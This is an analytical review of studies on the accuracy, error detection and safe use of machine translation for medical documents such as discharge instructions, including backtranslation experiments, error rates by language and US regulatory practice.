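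The language probably mattered too, because an English speaker can recognize some Spanish words and use them to confirm a suspicion, but can't do that with Chinese. This may help explain why the 2025 participants also scored higher before they got any help. The 2025 participants could also earn a bonus for accuracy, and they saw the feedback straight after their first decision, whereas the physicians went through all 28 sentences first.

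The two studies also defined a right decision differently. The 2025 study used bilingual annotators' judgments of whether a translation was safe to share, while the 2023 study scored physicians' decisions by whether the translation was adequate. At least four of the 13 inadequate translations in 2023 carried only a mild or insignificant risk. A physician who judged one of these translations good enough lost points, although giving it to the patient would probably have done little harm.

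Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. A useful next experiment would give physicians real and artificial errors in both Spanish and Chinese.

An earlier experiment had less favorable results for backtranslation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote messages for web forms and had software translate them into Czech or Estonian. Backtranslation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations they submitted. These users had a harder job than the later participants because they had to fix a bad translation by rewording the English, whereas a physician can decide not to hand it over without knowing how to fix it. In one successful case, the software had translated "English"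 in "I teach my son English" as the Czech word for an Englishman, and the user fixed it by writing "English language".

### Errors that disappear on the way back

Backtranslation should reveal errors like the kidney-medicine one, because Chinese for "keep taking" is unlikely to come back as "stop taking". But translation software tends to produce plausible English, so it can turn a bad translation back into the sentence the user expected. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) tested this with farm machinery manuals in 24 languages. Oksanen planted errors in the translations, such as a service interval of 300 hours instead of 30, then had a small language model translate them back.

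Excluding deleted conditions, the original model's backtranslations revealed 87% of the planted errors. After the model was trained on the manufacturer's other manuals, its backtranslations revealed only 67%, although its scores on standard measures of translation quality rose. The drop was largest for errors that weakened "must" to "should" or "may", from 94% to 30%. The trained model had apparently learned the usual English wording and wrote that instead of translating the text it was given.

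The experiment involved no people, and the drop appeared in tests of one small model on one company's manuals. But discharge instructions also repeat stock phrases, so a hospital that trained a system on its own documents might get better translations but backtranslations that are less useful for spotting errors. It could avoid that problem by using a separate, general system for the backtranslation.

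Some evidence suggests that using the same system in both directions does not distort average results much. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) used backtranslation to test four leading language models from late 2025 on medical documents. Having a different model translate back changed the average similarity to the original by less than 0.001, on a scale where identical texts score 1. This supports using backtranslation to evaluate a system over many documents, but it does not show that a physician could rely on it to check one sentence, because a single instruction with its meaning reversed would hardly affect the average.

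Software could instead compare the original and the translation directly, without translating back. Oksanen trained the same small model to do this, and its detection rate rose from 22% to 90%. However, most of the alerts Oksanen sampled on real Finnish translations were false alarms. A physician who gets many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

### Learning from mistakes, and asking the recipient

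People might need less feedback if experience taught them when a system fails. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* reports a study of 452 participants at a public museum, in which feeling the effects of an error could prompt people to reconsider their reliance on MT. But Han and colleagues found that learning depended on knowing some of the original language. Participants with fluent or intermediate French improved with practice, while those with only basic French tended to pay for more and more professional translations. The groups were small, but the result is discouraging for physicians, who usually cannot read the patient's language at all. These participants also got a score after every round, whereas a physician may never hear that a translation was wrong.

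Asking recipients questions about a translation is a more direct way to check it, much like the teach-back that clinicians already use. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), English speakers recorded requests about health and everyday matters, which software translated into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers answered questions about the translation, and a bilingual person marked their answers. The senders rated how usable the translation was before and after seeing the results. Across 1,738 exchanges, average ratings fell in every group of speakers. They fell most among native Hindi speakers, from 3.76 to 3.35 out of 5, whose requests had also been translated less well.

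The share of correct answers predicted the final ratings much better than standard automatic quality scores did. But the senders gave those ratings after seeing how the recipients did, and without seeing the automatic scores, so the comparison favoured the questions. Attanasio and colleagues also relied on a bilingual person to mark the answers. A physician without a bilingual person to help would have to translate the answers by machine, which carries the same risk as machine-translated teach-back.

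## Measured translation errors in health care, and whether better systems weaken the case

Salehi and her co-authors rely on *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) when they argue that mistranslation endangers patients. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of emergency-department discharge instructions (647 sentences), which clinicians had typed for individual patients, into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators put the results back into English, and two clinicians judged whether each sentence had kept its content and how much harm any error might do.

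| | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate sentences | 53 (8%) | 125 (19%) |
| Potentially harmful sentences | 15 (2%) | 50 (8%) |
| Harmful share of the inaccurate sentences | 28% | 40% |

Kurtzman's account for UCSF wrongly gave the 2% and 8% as shares of the inaccurate translations. That would mean about one potentially harmful sentence in Spanish and ten in Chinese, but the researchers found 15 and 50.

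A patient takes home a whole set of instructions. If 8% of sentences were harmful, as in the Chinese translations, and the errors were independent, a ten-sentence set would contain at least one harmful sentence with probability 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. At 2%, the figure is about 18%. The sets in the study averaged only six or seven sentences, which lowers the Chinese figure to about 41%. The true share of sets with a harmful sentence was probably lower still, because errors were more common in sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes, and a clinician who makes such mistakes in one sentence is likely to make them in the next. The researchers also deliberately included extra instructions about medication changes.

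Some translation errors came from mistakes in the English. One clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and Google Translate rendered the typo literally, as a mark on the patient's back. The English instruction about kidney medicine had no such mistake, but Google Translate got it wrong in both Spanish and Chinese, and the researchers rated both versions life-threatening.

### Newer systems do well in Spanish and less well elsewhere

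Khoong later worked on a similar test of ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. Both were less accurate in Russian. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review of AI interpreting in health care, gives Kong's figures as about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. At most 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. That is a large improvement on the rough estimate of 41% for Chinese in 2019, provided the two studies judged harm in the same way.

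Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, compared ChatGPT-4o with professional translators in six languages. For each of 20 real texts from a children's hospital, they obtained a translation by ChatGPT-4o, the same translation corrected by a professional, and a professional translation from scratch. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing which was which.

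| Language | Ratings of ChatGPT-4o alone, compared with professionals | Minutes to correct its draft | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Similar | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Bengali | Similar | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Somewhat lower | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Arabic | Somewhat lower | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | Much lower | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Armenian | Much lower | 11.2 | 13.0 |

ChatGPT-4o's Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations. Human correction raised ChatGPT-4o's average to 3.9 but took almost as long as translating from scratch. The Somali drafts were among the worst, yet correcting them took under four minutes, and the corrected versions still scored below professional translations on adequacy and fluency. The person correcting them may have left errors in, so requiring human review of every translation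 does not guarantee good translations.

Martos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI translations of discharge instructions into Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali were non-inferior to professional ones, meaning worse by no more than a margin set in advance. Briva-Iglesias (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* that the AI translations met this standard only in Spanish, and only for adequacy and error severity.

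A conference abstract from May 2026, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, has results more favourable to machine translation. Professional interpreters rated translations of 53 randomly chosen instructions without knowing who or what had produced them. ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate were non-inferior to professionals on adequacy, meaning and severity in Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese. The raters often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

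ChatGPT-4o's Chinese therefore passed in this study, while Brewster and colleagues rated it below professional work. Both results can be right, because a system can be measurably worse than a professional and still fall within this study's margin of half a point on a five-point scale. If one instruction in ten dropped from a perfect 5 to a dangerous 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.4. The researchers counted clinically significant errors separately and found no significant difference, but 53 instructions per language are too few to rule out a difference in rare errors.

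Small samples are a problem in other studies too. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Only ChatGPT-4 produced no potentially harmful errors. But the researchers used just four instructions, so each tool produced only 12 translations. A tool that makes such an error in one translation out of five would still have about a 7% chance of producing 12 without one.

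### Amharic and Tigrinya

The worst errors occur in languages with little training data. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, used Google Translate to translate 500 medical sentences into each of Amharic and Tigrinya. Half came from World Health Organization documents and half from hospital discharge summaries. Native speakers rated the translations, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

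In Tigrinya, Google Translate consistently turned "antibiotics" into "insecticide", so one patient would have read that they were being sent home with insecticide to take by mouth. In Amharic, it turned an aim to "wean down this medication" into an aim to cut off breasts. It also omitted the drug's name from a prescription for amoxicillin but kept the dose. For both languages, more than 17% of the mistranslations in the discharge material carried a high clinical risk. The researchers had picked sentences to show a wide variety of errors, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary sentence is mistranslated.

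The insecticide error complicates Salehi's claim that AI systems fail unpredictably. Google Translate made it repeatedly in both sets of documents, so a hospital that knew about it could warn staff or correct the word automatically. But someone who reads Tigrinya has to find such errors first, and rewording the English can't reliably replace that check. Nigatu and colleagues tried paraphrasing the source sentences and translating through a related language, and both methods removed some errors but left others and introduced new ones.

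Stronger models may have narrowed the gap between languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 documents into eight languages. After backtranslation, the average similarity to the original was 0.952 for Tagalog and Haitian Creole and 0.948 for Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese, a difference that could be due to chance. But the models' translations matched professional ones less closely in Tagalog and Haitian Creole than in the better-resourced languages.

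These results are encouraging, but the documents were cancer education materials and vaccine information sheets, which are much more carefully written than a note typed at the end of a shift. Software also scored the translations, whereas people read them in the other studies, which tested older systems. Developers have since released better models, so those older studies probably overstate the errors of the best systems available in late 2026. It is hard to say by how much, and in which languages, without bilingual clinicians reading the new models' translations.

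### How much validation is enough?

Khoong has become more willing to see hospitals use MT. In the UCSF Action Research Center interview *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, she said they could consider it for low-risk written communication from English to Spanish. Her main argument is that most studies compare MT with professional translation, but many patients get neither. She cited one study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received written discharge instructions in that language. For the rest, the fair comparison is between MT and instructions in English. She expects that refusing to use MT in low-risk situations will eventually do more harm than using it.

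This is a good argument, and it shows where an average is useful. A hospital choosing between machine-translated Spanish and plain English for thousands of routine messages needs to know the average harm from each, by language and type of text, but not which individual messages are wrong. For that decision, better systems do weaken the case for caution.

Salehi's question about the individual output matters again when there is an alternative to using it as is, such as sending it to a translator. At Brewster's average of about seven minutes per text, correcting 100 sets of discharge instructions would take nearly 12 hours. A hospital with three hours of a translator's time could check about 25 of them, and would want to choose the 25 most likely to be dangerous. A better translation system would produce fewer bad translations, but wouldn't help the hospital identify those that remained. The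 quality labels in the physician experiment were poor at identifying bad translations.

Some Stanford researchers want hospitals to match the amount of testing to the risk. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes their February 2026 paper, whose lead author was also Anyaegbuna. Hospitals would skip new baseline studies where the evidence is already good, as with GPT-4o in Spanish, and spend the money on ongoing monitoring. New applications, high-risk uses and poorly served languages would need independent trials before any patient saw a translation. An AI translation would pass if patients understood it as well as they understood a certified human one. Researchers would also register their studies in a public database, which would make it harder to publish only the favorable results.

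Monitoring would require bilingual staff to check a sample of translations, because patients don't know what the English meant and so cannot report most errors. If 1% of instructions contained a dangerous error, a reviewer who checked 100 at random would have a 37% chance of finding none. Checking 300 would cut that to about 5%. A large hospital could manage this in Spanish, but a clinic with few Somali-speaking patients might take years to collect 300 documents, and the vendor would have changed the model several times by then.

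### What US rules require and what Californian hospitals do

Federal rules already limit the use of unchecked machine translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its current regulations require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex (Haynes 2026, *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a report for the California Health Care Foundation). Wu and colleagues cite the regulation as 45 CFR 92.201. Accuracy seems essential in discharge instructions that contain drug doses, so a hospital that gave patients the raw output from the studies above would probably break the rule, even in Spanish.

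Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed, said federal rules do not clearly define which conversations are "critical", so each organisation has to decide for itself. Haynes found that Californian providers usually treat appointment scheduling, reminders, educational material and pre-visit questionnaires as less critical. However, her list of low-risk uses also includes notes that patients receive after discharge, which could contain an instruction very like the kidney one.

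Most of the organisations she describes still have a person check the translation. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, interpreters correct drafts from Jaide Health, a translation startup. They used to spend up to two hours on the documents for one discharge and now spend five to ten minutes. In Jaide's own evaluation, which used the interpreters' feedback, more than 99% of the Spanish discharge summaries were "medically acceptable". Asian Health Services, a clinic network in Oakland, has multilingual staff review every written translation and does not use AI for interpreting.

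Contra Costa Health also requires a person to check any clinical translation, but gives clinicians some discretion in emergencies, for example to pass on treatment instructions when no interpreter is available. The exception is humane and probably unavoidable, but it means that patients are most likely to get an unchecked translation when they need urgent care at night and speak a rare language. An error would also be more likely and more dangerous in those cases.

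Sorting texts by topic can also understate the risk of follow-up instructions, which may look like scheduling. In the 2019 study, 12% of follow-up instructions translated into Chinese were potentially harmful, compared with 16% of medication instructions. A patient who misreads a follow-up instruction could miss a warning to come back at once.

### How far researchers have taken up the user-centred approach

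*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, which Carpuat wrote with 19 others, including Khoong, argues that researchers should judge a translation by its fitness for a particular purpose. It suggests giving raters an "evaluation brief" that states who will read the translation and what they will use it for. The paper cites an estimate that 99.97% of MT users are not professional translators, and a survey of 2,520 British public-service workers in which a third had used MT at work, mostly without training.

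Its case study on clinical care draws on Mehandru's interviews and physician experiment and on Robertson's thesis, so the work of Salehi's group clearly shaped that part. But the paper grew out of a meeting that Salehi organised with Carpuat and Toru Ishida, so this is not independent praise. Nigatu and colleagues adopted the physician experiment's rating scheme and, because of its results, used backtranslation to select sentences, but Mehandru is one of their co-authors. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), by Huang, Saha and colleagues, who are less closely connected to Salehi, cites Mehandru's work on reliance as background. Carpuat and her co-authors say that most work on the new, multi-stage ways of translating with language models still centres on the system.

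The medical studies rate the severity of errors as well as the wording, and Brewster and colleagues included family caregivers among the raters. But Briva-Iglesias finds that evaluations still neglect whether patients understand a translation and act on it correctly. Khoong likewise said in her interview that no studies yet show an effect on the quality of care.

Accuracy may not be enough even in Spanish. Huang and colleagues interviewed 14 people who help Spanish-speaking patients deal with the US health system, and the interviewees described low literacy and privacy worries as barriers to using AI tools. The English originals in Brewster's study were at about a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, so even a faithful translation could be too hard for many of the patients who receive it.

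*Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages*, a 2026 study of Google Translate, did test whether readers understood the translations, using made-up cases. The researchers also used Google Translate to translate the questionnaire, then had ChatGPT check the grammar. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the reader had misunderstood the medicine instructions or that the question had been mistranslated.
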